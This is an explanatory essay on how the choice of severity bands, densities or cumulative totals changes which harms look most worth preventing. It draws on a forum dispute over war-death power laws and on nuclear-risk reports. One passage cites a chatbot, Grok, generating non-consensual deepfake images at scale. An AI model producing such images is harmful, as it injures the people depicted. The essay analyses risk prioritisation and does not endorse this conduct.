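# How the framing of severity bands changes which AI harms look most worth preventing

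## Severity bands and three ways of comparing them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Incidents range from one person's loss, such as a fraud or a death, to possible human extinction. A regulator or charitable funder with a limited budget wants to know whether it would prevent the most harm by trying to reduce minor, serious or catastrophic incidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts on 24 AI risks, cites one approach from the ISO 31000 risk management standard, which is to rank risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

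This advice doesn't specify what counts as one risk. A funder can attach a likelihood and an impact to "incidents that kill exactly 50 people", to "incidents that kill between 10 and 99" and to "incidents that kill at least 10". The same facts can produce opposite rankings depending on which of these three kinds of risk the funder compares.

### The terms

A severity band is a range of harm that people treat as one category, such as 1 to 99 deaths. A severity curve shows how likely or how frequent incidents of each size are. Expected harm is each harm's size multiplied by its probability, summed over the cases considered. *Risk Curve*, a page in a TU Delft engineering textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year. The other would kill 100 people and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. Each adds 0.1 expected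 deaths a year, so the total is 0.2.

The exceedance probability is the probability that an incident is at least a given size. In the Delft example, the yearly chance of an accident with at least 10 deaths is 0.011, and with at least 100 deaths it is 0.001. Exceedance probabilities are convenient and insurers use them constantly, but they aren't multiplied by size, so they can't show by themselves which sizes of incident account for the most expected harm. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, gives both the exceedance probability and the expected loss for the five standard categories of hurricane, using made-up probabilities and losses. A Category 5 storm costs 15 million and has an annual probability of 0.003, so its expected loss is 45,000 a year. A Category 1 storm costs 1 million and has a probability of 0.04, which gives 40,000 a year. The expected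 loss is highest for Category 2, where a loss of 3 million and a probability of 0.03 give 90,000. The exceedance probability doesn't show this peak, because it rises steadily from 0.003 for Category 5 alone to about 0.087 for all five categories together.

With these terms in hand, there are three ways to compare small incidents with large ones:

- Point-density framing compares expected harm per unit of severity at two exact sizes, for example at 100 and at 100,000 deaths.
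- Interval framing compares the total expected harm inside two bands.
- Cumulative framing compares everything at or above a threshold, either as a probability or as expected harm.

### One record, several rankings

Suppose an incident register holds 1,011 fatal AI incidents. A thousand of them killed one person each, ten killed 50 people each, and one killed 2,000. The numbers are invented. Sorted into bands (nothing falls between 100 and 999 deaths), they look like this:

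| Band, in deaths per incident | Incidents | Deaths in the band | Deaths divided by band width | Deaths at or above the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 111 | 3,500 |
| 10 to 99 | 10 | 500 | about 5.6 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 1 | 2,000 | about 0.22 | 2,000 |

The largest incidents come first under the interval framing, with 2,000 deaths against 1,000 and 500 in the other bands. This comparison is natural for choosing between programmes that each work on one band. A programme that halved deaths in the top band would have saved 1,000 people, and one that halved them in the bottom band would have saved 500. The table doesn't show whether halving deaths is equally feasible or would cost the same in both bands.

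The fourth column reverses the order because it divides each band's deaths by the band's width, meaning the number of possible death tolls it covers. The width is nine for the bottom band, 90 for the middle band and 9,000 for the top band. The top band has twice as many deaths as the bottom band but is 1,000 times as wide, so the bottom band's figure is 500 times as large.

Dividing by width is sometimes justified. A finite record has no real density at an exact size. This one, for example, contains an incident with 2,000 deaths but none with 1,999 or 2,001. Spreading a band's deaths evenly across its width gives an estimate of how much harm lies in a slice one death wide. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the statistics of such curves, Newman recommends dividing counts by bin width whenever a histogram's bins differ in width, because otherwise its shape partly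 reflects the choice of bins. Dividing by width is right for drawing a curve, but it seems a strange choice for setting a budget, since hardly any policy would prevent incidents with 2,000 deaths and leave those with 2,001 untouched. A dispute over small and large wars was largely about this difference.

The top band's lead on the interval framing rests on a single event. Had the register closed a day earlier, the band might have been empty, and the one-death incidents would have led with 1,000 of 1,500 deaths. Newman notes that bins in the tail of a distribution hold few samples and are therefore noisy. Expected harm is an average over everything that could have happened, and a record with one catastrophe in it gives a very poor estimate of that average.

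The ranking also depends on what the register counts as one incident. If all 1,000 single deaths came from the same fault in a medical chatbot, a regulator could reasonably log them as one incident with 1,000 deaths. The bottom band would then be empty and the top band would hold 3,000 deaths. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a real case with this structure in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They judge that each non-consensual deepfake image generated by the chatbot Grok might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5.

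### Why cumulative totals always favour the lower threshold

The cumulative death totals in the last column of the table fall from 3,500 to 2,500 to 2,000 as the threshold rises. In any record and on any severity curve, such totals can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises, because every incident that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones. For example, the 2,500 deaths in incidents that killed at least 10 people include the 2,000 in the incident that killed at least 1,000. The same is true of exceedance probabilities. Of the 1,011 incidents, 11 (about 1.1%) killed at least 10 people, and one (about 0.1%) killed at least 1,000.

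The order was fixed before anyone looked at the data, so the column is not evidence that small incidents deserve priority.

Cumulative totals are informative when expressed as shares. In the invented record, incidents with at least 1,000 deaths account for 2,000 of the 3,500 deaths (57%), and incidents with at least 10 deaths account for 71%. These shares could easily have been different. Without the one catastrophe, incidents with at least 10 deaths would have accounted for a third of all deaths. A reader who has only a cumulative table can also compare intervals by subtracting neighbouring totals. For example, 3,500 minus 2,500 gives the 1,000 deaths in the lowest band.

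### Power laws and their two exponents

Three clumps of incidents are easy to tabulate, but real incidents come in many sizes, and analysts often summarise them with a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution. On this severity curve, the exceedance probability falls by the same factor each time the size grows tenfold. The probability is proportional to size to the power minus a, where a is the tail index and determines how fast the probability falls. Newman lists earthquakes, city populations and wars among the quantities that appear to follow power laws, usually only above some minimum size, though he regards some of the cases in his review as unconfirmed.

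If the tail index is 1 and 1,000 incidents each kill at least one person, then on average 100 of them kill at least 10, ten kill at least 100, and one kills at least 1,000. Density is the number of incidents per one-death slice of the scale. Between 10 and 100 deaths there are 90 incidents over a width of 90, or one per slice. Between 100 and 1,000 there are nine over a width of 900, or 0.01 per slice. So a tenfold increase in size divides the exceedance count (the number of incidents at least that large) by 10 and the density by 100. The exponent of the probability density, called the density exponent, is therefore 2.

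The density exponent is always the tail index plus one, because the density is the slope of the exceedance curve with the sign changed, and differentiating a power of size lowers the power by one. In Newman's example of a million simulated numbers, the density exponent is 2.5 and the cumulative plot falls with an exponent of 1.5.

A funder cares about harm, so each incident has to count in proportion to its size. In the example, the 90 incidents with between 10 and 100 deaths kill an average of about 26 people, and the nine with between 100 and 1,000 kill an average of about 256. Each band therefore totals roughly 2,300 deaths. But the lower band has ten times as much harm per unit of severity as the upper, because it is a tenth as wide.

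The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Harm per unit of severity is size times density, and it falls with size to the power a. The two bands in the example are equal-ratio bands, meaning that the upper edge is always the same multiple of the lower edge. The width of such a band grows in step with its lower edge, which cancels one power of the decline, so the band's total harm falls only with the power a minus 1. For a tenfold step up in severity this gives:

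| Tail index | Density exponent | Harm per unit of severity | Total harm in an equal-ratio band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | falls about 3.2-fold | rises about 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2 | falls 10-fold | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | falls about 32-fold | falls about 3.2-fold |

Under any power law, the point-density framing favours the smaller incident, because the tail index is always positive. That makes it nearly as predictable as the nested totals. The interval framing with equal-ratio bands can favour either the smaller or the larger band, depending on whether the tail index is above or below 1.

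Confusing the two exponents puts the answer off by one power of severity. An analyst who reads a published density exponent of 2 as a tail index will conclude that expected deaths drop tenfold with each tenfold step in severity, when they are actually the same in every band. Over three steps, the error is a factor of 1,000. The symbol α doesn't show which exponent is meant, because Newman uses it for the density exponent, while *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* uses it for the exponent in the cumulative formula. For the same distribution, Newman's α is therefore higher by one.

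If a researcher counts observations in equal-ratio bins and fits a line without dividing by bin width, the slope is off by exactly one. In *On Estimating the Exponent of Power-Law Frequency Distributions*, White, Enquist and Green identify a published study that made this mistake, Meehan's 2006 ecological study of the sizes of individual organisms, which reported that the data matched the theory. With the slope corrected, the number of organisms falls with size much more steeply than the theory predicts, and the data count against the proposed mechanism.

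The tail index also determines the share of all harm above a threshold, by a formula that Newman derives for wealth but that applies equally to deaths. With a tail index of 1.5, incidents at least 100 times the minimum size make up one in 1,000 incidents and account for 10% of the harm. With a tail index of 1.1, they make up about 0.6% of incidents and account for about 63% of the harm. At 1 or below, the formula breaks down because the total has no finite value, and any actual sum depends heavily on the largest incident in the record. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the real expected harm is finite. But if the tail index is below 1, most of that expected harm depends on whether the curve continues up to that limit, and nobody has data on incidents near that size.

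### Equal-ratio bands and the logarithmic scale

A linear axis is impractical for harms that range from one death to eight billion. At one centimetre per 1,000 deaths, it would be 80 kilometres long, and every incident with fewer than 100 deaths would fall in the first millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives the same length to each tenfold increase, so the whole range takes just under ten steps. TU Delft says engineers plot exceedance curves for deaths on logarithmic scales because the range is so wide. On such a plot, a power law becomes a straight line and bands that span equal ratios appear equally wide.

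Some official scales work this way. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. For AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that where historical data are scarce, assessors should estimate likelihood and severity within coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than claim precise probabilities. That seems sensible, and it also favours the interval framing, since a forecaster can have a usable opinion about the chance of 100 to 1,000 deaths without having one about the chance of exactly 437.

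Equal ratios matter in an interval comparison because uneven bands distort it. On the curve with a tail index of 1, each tenfold band holds the same expected harm. If the two lowest are merged into a single band from 1 to 100 deaths, it holds twice as much as the band from 100 to 1,000 because it covers two steps. The severity levels that Wisakanto and colleagues define widen towards the top instead. Their six levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, so the ratio between successive edges grows from 20 to about 143. They chose widening steps to reflect how AI harms might cascade through society, and they use the levels to assign risk ratings, for which equal ratios are not essential. Someone who used the levels to compare expected harm would need to correct for the widening. On the same curve, the level from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths would hold about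 1.7 times the expected harm of the level from 1 to 20, only because it spans a larger ratio.

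## A dispute over small and large wars

A donor who wants to reduce nuclear risk could try to prevent a terrorist attack or a war between great powers. *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, a report by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, compares the two. It assumes that an act of nuclear terrorism would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion, and concludes that, all else equal, focusing on preventing the war would be 10,000 times more effective. A footnote adds that all else is obviously not equal, since much depends on whether anyone can manage escalation. The report still generally advises donors to prioritize preventing the largest nuclear wars.

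The multiplier of 10,000 is 1 billion divided by 100,000 and doesn't account for probability. Elsewhere, the same report treats risk as a function of probability and consequence, and it advises donors to favour the rivalries most likely to lead to war.

### From 10,000 to 63,000

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Vasco Grilo (2024) objected that a donor has to multiply the benefit of preventing a war by the chance of the war happening. Most of his post is about a model of population losses up to extinction, but the dispute started with a short calculation about war deaths.

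Grilo used a tail index of 1.6, the mean of a set of estimates between 1.35 and 1.74. Whether 1.6 is the right index depends on the records of past wars. The density exponent is one higher, 2.6, so the density is lower at exactly 100,000 deaths than at exactly 100 by a factor of 1,000 to the power 2.6, or about 63 million. A war with 100,000 deaths kills 1,000 times as many people as one with 100, so the expected deaths per unit of severity fall by a factor of about 63,000 (63 million divided by 1,000). In general, they are proportional to size to the power minus 1.6.

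Grilo thought spending should, as a starting point, be proportional to this quantity. On that basis, spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly would be 0.00158% as large (about one part in 63,000).

The two events in the Founders Pledge example are 10,000 times apart in size, not 1,000. A donor who ignores probability would therefore favour the war by a factor of 10,000. Under the point-density framing with this index, Grilo's formula instead favours the attack, the smaller event, by a factor of 10,000 to the power 1.6, or about 2.5 million.

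### Bands instead of exact sizes

Two days later Stan Pinsent, director of research at the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of charitable causes, replied that the density was the wrong tool. No programme targets wars with exactly 100 deaths. More realistically, he wrote, one intervention might make wars with 10 to 100 deaths less likely and another might do the same for wars with 100,000 to 1 million. He calculated that the first would be only 63 times as valuable as the second (1,000 to the power 0.6).

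The exponent is right for equal-ratio bands, where it is the tail index minus one. But the two bands Pinsent named start at 10 and 100,000 deaths, so they are 10,000 times apart.

Grilo caught this and worked out the bands directly. On a power law with a tail index of 1.6, the expected deaths from wars between two sizes are proportional to the lower size to the power minus 0.6, minus the upper size to the power minus 0.6. The other terms are the same for every band and cancel in a ratio. For the two bands this gives:

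- 10 to 100 deaths: 0.2512 − 0.0631 = 0.1881
- 100,000 to 1 million deaths: 0.001 − 0.000251 = 0.000749

The first figure is 251 times the second. The shortcut gives the same answer when applied to the right distance, because 10,000 to the power 0.6 is 251.

Pinsent's figure of 63 is correct for a different pair of bands. At the end of the same comment, he described his framing as 100 to 1,000 deaths against 100,000 to 1 million. Those bands are 1,000 times apart, and the formula gives a ratio of 63 for them. Both men used the same formula, and their answers differed only because they started the lower band at different points.

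The gap between 63 and 63,000 matters much more. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Christian Ruhl's longer report for Founders Pledge (2023), uses a figure of about $32.1 million for philanthropic spending on nuclear security in 2021. If that sum were divided between two sizes of war 1,000 times apart, in proportion to expected harm, the deadlier wars would get about $500 with a ratio of 63,000 and about $500,000 with a ratio of 63.

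### Narrowing the bands

In the same reply, Grilo remarked that the ratio for Pinsent's bands would tend to 63,000 as the upper edges moved towards the lower ones. This is false for these two bands whichever way they shrink, although in general it depends on how the bands shrink. The remark sounds plausible because a very narrow band is close to a single point.

Narrowing both bands in proportion doesn't change the ratio of their expected deaths. Wars with 10 to 20 deaths account for 251 times the expected deaths of wars with 100,000 to 200,000. The ratio is also 251 when the bands are 10 to 11 deaths and 100,000 to 110,000. The upper edge is the same multiple of the lower edge in both bands, so narrowing them removes the same share of expected deaths from each.

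If both bands have the same width in deaths, the ratio is far above 63,000. A band from 10 to 11 deaths has about 2.3 million times the expected deaths of a band from 100,000 to 100,001. As the common width goes to zero, the ratio tends to 10,000 to the power 1.6, or about 2.5 million. The limit would be 63,000 if the bands started 1,000 times apart, for example at 100 and 100,000 deaths. Grilo probably still had his original pair of sizes in mind.

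There are two limits because a density is an amount per unit, and the analyst chooses the unit. Grilo's density is the number of expected deaths per slice one death wide. If the slices were instead 1% wide, a slice would cover one death at 100 deaths and 1,000 deaths at 100,000. This would cut the ratio between the two sizes from 63,000 to 63 without any change in the facts about war.

A 1% slice is a small step on a logarithmic scale. Expected deaths per logarithmic unit equal expected deaths per unit of severity, measured in deaths, multiplied by size, so they fall as size to the power minus 0.6. Equal-ratio bands follow the same rule, so the two methods always agree when the distribution is a power law. The ratio differs on other scales. If an analyst measured severity by the square root of the death toll, the density of expected deaths would be about 2,000 times higher at 100 deaths than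 at 100,000. Switching from deaths to thousands of deaths does not change the ratio, because it rescales every slice by the same factor.

Pinsent made a related point about Grilo's population model, which measures severity by dividing the population at the start of a year by the population at the end. If the year starts with 100 people, ending with 90 to 100 gives a ratio of 1 to 1.11, while ending with 10 to 20 gives a ratio of 5 to 10. Both ranges cover ten people, but the second is 45 times as wide on Grilo's scale. Pinsent noted that the height of the density curve doesn't capture such differences in width.

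The total for a band doesn't have this problem, because the expected deaths from wars that kill between 100 and 1,000 people are the same however the axis is drawn. An analyst still has to choose the band's edges, and a bad choice can distort the comparison, but readers can see the edges and object to them. The unit in a density is much easier to miss. Pinsent also had a practical reason for letting bands widen with size. Uncertainty about a death toll grows at least in proportion to the toll. A forecaster who expects a war to kill 100,000 people could easily be wrong by 50,000, which is far more than the possible error for a skirmish.

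### Two cumulative versions

Pinsent described his method as using the cumulative distribution in place of the density. Taken literally, this description could mean either of two calculations, whose results differ by a factor of 1,000.

One comparison uses the probability of a war with at least a given number of deaths, which is proportional to that number to the power minus 1.6. Wars with at least 100 deaths are therefore about 63,000 times as likely as wars with at least 100,000. This matches Grilo's number because multiplying a probability density by size and adding up the density above a threshold both raise the exponent by one, from minus 2.6 to minus 1.6. But Grilo's number is a ratio of expected deaths at two exact sizes, while this one is a ratio of how often wars at or above each size happen.

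The other calculation compares expected deaths. With a tail index of 1.6, wars above any threshold kill about 2.7 times the threshold on average, so the average is roughly 267 deaths for wars above a threshold of 100 and 267,000 for wars above a threshold of 100,000. The rarer wars are 1,000 times as deadly on average, so the ratio of expected deaths is 63,000 divided by 1,000, or 63. Pinsent in effect computed this ratio, since he kept Grilo's multiplication by size and only replaced the density with the exceedance probability.

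| Quantity compared, with a tail index of 1.6 | Sizes 1,000 times apart | Sizes 10,000 times apart |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one event, ignoring probability | 1,000 in favour of the larger | 10,000 in favour of the larger |
| Expected deaths per unit of severity | 63,000 in favour of the smaller | 2.5 million in favour of the smaller |
| Probability of at least that size | 63,000 in favour of the smaller | 2.5 million in favour of the smaller |
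| Expected deaths in equal-ratio bands | 63 in favour of the smaller | 251 in favour of the smaller |
| Expected deaths at or above that size | 63 in favour of the smaller | 251 in favour of the smaller |

The numbers in the bottom two rows are consistent, but only the row on equal-ratio bands is evidence about priorities, because cumulative totals are higher for the lower threshold on any curve. With equal-ratio bands, the lower band would have the smaller total if the tail index were 0.8.

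### What a grant does to the probabilities

Donors pay to change the risk, so the ranking also depends on what a grant is supposed to change. Founders Pledge and its critics disagree mostly because they made different assumptions about this, which neither side stated at first.

Suppose a grant lowers the yearly chance of the event it targets by one in a million. It would save an expected 0.1 lives a year if it targeted the terrorist attack and 1,000 if it targeted the all-out war, a 10,000-fold difference regardless of how likely either event was to begin with. The Founders Pledge multiplier of 10,000 is therefore right for grants that reduce probability by equal absolute amounts.

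The band ratios are based on the assumption that a grant removes 1% of whatever risk it targets. Such a grant prevents 1% of the expected deaths from that risk, so the number of lives it saves is proportional to the number of expected deaths. Under this assumption, cutting the frequency of wars with 10 to 100 deaths by 1% saves 251 times as many lives as cutting the frequency of wars with 100,000 to 1 million deaths by 1%.

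Pinsent's own wording shows how easy it is to confuse the assumptions. He asked readers to suppose that both interventions reduce the probability of their wars "by the same amount", which literally means an equal absolute reduction. That would reverse his conclusion. On Grilo's curve, wars in the lower band kill an average of about 20 people and wars in the upper band about 205,000, so the intervention against large wars would be about 10,000 times as valuable. His figure of 63 makes sense only if he meant an equal percentage reduction.

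Equal absolute cuts in probability are implausible when the starting probabilities are far apart. On this curve, wars in the lower band are about 2.5 million times as frequent as wars in the upper one. If there were one small war a year, there would be one large war every 2.5 million years, and no grant could lower its yearly chance by a whole percentage point because that chance is already far below one point. Equal proportional cuts are always possible, but they may not be realistic. Work on great-power crises might remove 5% of the risk of the largest wars for the same money that would remove 0.01% of the risk of small ones. Preventing large wars would then be the better buy, because the proportional cut would be 500 times as large and the break-even point in this example is 251 times.

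Grilo's spending rule also assumes that each doubling of the budget for a category of war removes the same share of its expected deaths. The next dollar then does the most good where expected deaths are highest relative to the money already spent, so a funder should spend in proportion to expected deaths. This is a reasonable rule for budgets, but only if the categories are ones a programme can work on, and a programme can't target wars by their exact death toll.

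The proportional assumption doesn't necessarily support Grilo's ranking for the two events that Founders Pledge chose. With equal proportional cuts, the war stays ahead unless the attack is more than 10,000 times as likely. Ruhl cites an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If only one such war in ten would kill a billion people, terrorists would have to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon nearly four times a year for the attack to be 10,000 times as likely. They have never done so. Readers who accept Rodriguez's estimate, even roughly, should keep the Founders Pledge ranking and drop only the multiplier, but those who trust the power law for wars in general would put the chance of the billion-death war far lower. Choosing different bands can't settle this disagreement because it is about the severity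 curve.

Founders Pledge itself assumed proportional cuts in probability when it calculated cost-effectiveness. In an appendix, Ruhl multiplies probability by deaths for two bands of nuclear catastrophe, those that kill 10% to 95% of humanity and those that kill more. He assumes that doubling philanthropic spending would reduce the probability of each by 1% of its current value, and warns that the entire calculation depends on this subjective guess. For simplicity, he uses the minimum death toll in each band, which is 900 million for the first and 8.55 billion for the second, given a population of 9 billion.

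On these numbers, the upper band is 9.5 times as deadly as the lower one, so it has more expected deaths only if it is more than about a tenth as likely. Ruhl also cites a May 2023 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that a nuclear catastrophe would have a 5% chance of killing at least 95% of humanity. With that figure, the lower band would have about twice the expected deaths of the upper band. The true gap would be wider, because counting each catastrophe at its band's minimum death toll understates the lower band much more than the upper one. On this arithmetic, a donor who cared only about deaths would not put the largest nuclear wars first.

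### Harm that grows faster than the war

Ruhl's main argument for focusing on large wars is that the damage grows faster than the war does, and this argument doesn't depend on the 10,000 multiplier. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people, so simple scaling would predict 7 to 14 million deaths from 100 such bombs. One study he cites estimated that a war on that scale between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through starvation, because soot in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Ruhl's rule of thumb is that 100 times as many bombs could mean 1,000 times as many deaths. He stresses that the climate effects are very uncertain and that other researchers expect much less cooling.

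If the horizontal axis already shows deaths, the figures already include part of this argument, since a war that starves 250 million people sits further to the right. The argument can still change the ranking if it implies a heavier tail. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of bombs used in nuclear wars follows a power law with a tail index of 1.6, and that deaths grow by a factor of 1,000 for every factor of 100 in bombs. Deaths then follow a power law with a tail index of about 1.07. For equal-ratio bands 1,000 times apart in deaths, the smaller band's lead shrinks from a factor of 63 to about 1.6.

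Some of the harm doesn't show up in a death toll. Ruhl worries that the largest wars could cause civilisation to collapse permanently or leave survivors under lasting totalitarian rule. A funder can allow for this by treating a war's badness as rising faster than its deaths. On Grilo's curve, the larger of two bands spanning the same ratio of deaths matters more if badness rises faster than deaths to the power 1.6, so a war 1,000 times as deadly would have to count as more than 63,000 times as bad. That is hard to justify when comparing 100 deaths with 100,000, since neither war threatens civilisation, but it seems much more reasonable when comparing 1 million deaths with 1 billion.

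A real programme can also affect several severity bands at once. Grilo's post discusses a 2020 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and co-authors that describes three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a disaster from starting, stopping it from becoming a global catastrophe, and keeping it from reaching everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities that each layer fails, so halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction. Grilo accepted this but pointed out that the early layers are needed more often and in less severe disasters. Halving the number of disasters that start also halves the number of small ones, whereas halving the chance that a global catastrophe reaches everyone affects only extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was explicitly about extinction, and agreed that society should put more emphasis on the first two layers,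 prevention and response, because they also serve its other values.

Preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon likewise makes both small and large nuclear wars less likely, so a donor who funds it doesn't have to choose between bands. The work that Founders Pledge considers most neglected, such as keeping a limited nuclear war from escalating, keeps wars in the lower band that would otherwise reach the upper one. The value of that work depends on how often small wars grow, which can't be worked out from a list of death tolls or the 10,000 multiplier.

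### What each side conceded

Pinsent accepted the correction to 251 but still thought it a far better multiplier than 63,000. He asked what would count as spending to save lives in wars 1,000 times as deadly, and guessed nuclear bunkers rather than bulletproof vests. Grilo answered by comparing wars of 10,000 and 10 million deaths. The deadlier war would be more likely to involve several great powers, so a funder would want to improve relations between NATO, China and Russia. The example rather supports Pinsent, because better relations between great powers would reduce the risk of large wars of many sizes, not just those with 10 million deaths.

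Grilo then conceded that Pinsent might be right and that interventions against war deaths "may be better conceptualised as preventing deaths within a given severity range". He had used the density to stay consistent with Founders Pledge, which had compared two exact death tolls, and said he should not have taken its example so literally. He kept his qualitative conclusion that smaller wars account for more expected deaths if war deaths follow a power law. That is true for any tail index above 1, including the 1.6 he used, but not for all power laws. He thought funders ultimately need cost-effectiveness analyses of particular interventions.

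Ruhl's longer report, published nine months before the exchange, took nearly the same view of categories. He wrote that donors are not choosing along a smooth spectrum of war sizes and need only the coarse insight that big wars as a category are disproportionately worse than very limited ones. This supports the interval framing but leaves open how likely each category is.

Pinsent had one objection that Grilo did not answer. He asked whether the League of Nations and the United Nations should have spent more effort on small wars and less on large ones, and he thought even 63 was too high given the military deaths of the twentieth century. In his view, conflicts between great powers deserved the most attention, then other wars between states, then civil wars. Grilo said he did not know and would rather not rely on past deaths alone. Changing the bands wouldn't meet this objection. If the tail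 index were 1.6 all the way down to 100 deaths, wars that kill at least 100,000 people should account for only about 1.6% of the deaths from wars that kill at least 100, which is very hard to reconcile with a century that included two world wars.

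## What the records of wars and disasters show

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson spent his last years compiling a list of deadly quarrels. He wanted to count every deliberate killing between about 1820 and 1950, whether in a murder, a riot or a world war. To put the quarrels on one scale, he gave each a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of its deaths. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0 and a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. He grouped the quarrels by nearest whole magnitude, so the magnitude 6 group runs from about 316,000 deaths to 3.2 million. The groups are equal-ratio bands, except for the lowest, which can't start below one death.

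Brian Hayes gives the main totals in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002), which shares its title with Richardson's posthumous book. The middle row below is the total of about 60 million minus the two end rows.

| Magnitude | Deaths per quarrel | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 9.7 million | about 16% |
| 1 to 6 | 4 to 3.2 million | about 14 million | about 24% |
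| 7 (the two world wars) | 3.2 million to 32 million | 36 million | about 60% |

The middle row covers six bands. Seven wars of magnitude 6, which killed between half a million and about 2 million people each, account for at least 5 million of the row's deaths. That leaves at most about 9 million for everything else in the row, from feuds with a handful of victims to wars with 300,000 dead.

The interval framing ranks the world wars first, with nearly four times as many deaths as the murders. Dividing by band width reverses the order, since magnitude 0 (the murders) has about 3.2 million deaths for each possible death toll and magnitude 7 (the world wars) has about 1.3. Hayes uses the totals and concludes that the world should "at all costs avoid the clash of the titans". He also notes that war causes only about 1% of all deaths, and that preventing drownings and car crashes would save more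 lives than abolishing war. A funder whose categories include accidents might therefore never compare wars at all.

The dip in the middle is probably too deep. Richardson took his murders from national crime reports and his wars from history books. According to Hayes's American Scientist article, both sources missed riots, raids and insurrections, which were too small for historians and too political for criminologists. Richardson filled the gap with estimates that he considered weak. He also left out deaths from famine and disease, which would presumably have added most to the largest wars.

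### What the exponent of 1.6 measures

Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the Correlates of War data, a widely used academic list. It covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Using a standard method, Clauset estimated that the power law holds from 7,061 battle deaths upward, with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. Random draws from this curve look much like the 51 wars that reached that size, but smaller wars deviate from it.

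Clauset's formula gives the probability that a war kills x people, so 1.53 is a density exponent and the tail index is 0.53. His remark that the mean, the variance or both are infinite when the exponent is below 3 confirms this, because the limit for a tail index would be 2.

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits power laws to several databases of conflicts and disasters, and also defines the exponent through the probability density. The last column of this table applies the rule for equal-ratio bands to the paper's results and to Clauset's.

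| Record | Density exponent | Tail index | Total deaths in a band, per tenfold step up in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 1.53 | 0.53 | rise 3.0-fold |
| Armed conflicts, 1946–2008 | 1.54 | 0.54 | rise 2.9-fold |
| Wars of all kinds, 1816–2007 | 1.63 | 0.63 | rise 2.3-fold |
| Battle-related deaths, 1989–2014 | 1.64 | 0.64 | rise 2.3-fold |
| Earthquakes, 1900–2013 | 1.51 | 0.51 | rise 3.1-fold |
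| Storms, 1900–2013 | 1.65 | 0.65 | rise 2.2-fold |
| Wildfires, 1900–2013 | 1.51 | 0.51 | rise 3.1-fold |
| Miscellaneous accidents, 1900–2013 | 1.81 | 0.81 | rise 1.5-fold |
| All disasters, 1900–2013 | 1.48 | 0.48 | rise 3.3-fold |

Every tail index in the table is below 1, but some of the fits are less precise than reported. The stated error for wildfires is 0.01, but the usual formula would give about 0.04 even with all 146 fires in the database, and the fit uses only those with more than 50 deaths.

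Grilo's tail index of 1.6 came from an informal review of six papers and one book on war deaths, whose estimates ranged from 1.35 to 1.74. The review writes the power law as a formula for the probability of an event of a given size, as Clauset does. It calls 1.6 low because most power laws have exponents between 2 and 3, which is the typical range for density exponents. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) likewise puts the published exponents for whole wars, including Clauset's, at about 1.5 to 1.7. So the range Grilo quoted consists of density exponents. He took them for tail indices and added one to get a density exponent of 2.6, when the density exponent was 1.6 and the tail index was 0.6. Pinsent adopted the same number, and neither of them noticed the mistake.

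The record of large wars fits a tail index of 0.53 much better than one of 1.53. The Correlates of War data give the Second World War 16,634,907 battle deaths, about 2,356 times Clauset's threshold. With a tail index of 0.53, a war above the threshold has a 1.6% chance of being at least that deadly, so the expected number among 51 such wars is about 0.8, and the actual record has one. With a tail index of 1.53, the expected number is about 0.0004, or one in some 2,800 records of this length. Clauset calculates a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which would be far too high if the tail index were 1.53.

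The result is the same over a much longer period. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths began about 24 years apart on average, those with at least 5 million about 93 years apart, and those with at least 50 million about 346 years apart. Each tenfold increase in size makes conflicts a little less than four times as rare, which corresponds to a tail index just under 0.6. With an index of 1.6, each tenfold increase would make them 40 times as rare.

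Cirillo and Taleb's parameter is easy to misread in a different way, because it is the inverse of the tail index. They report a "shape parameter" of about 1.5 for the raw death tolls and 1.6 after scaling each conflict to today's world population, which correspond to tail indices of about 0.67 and 0.63. An analyst who collects numbers near 1.5 from this literature can easily end up with two different quantities in one list, neither of them a tail index.

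### How the correction reverses the ranking

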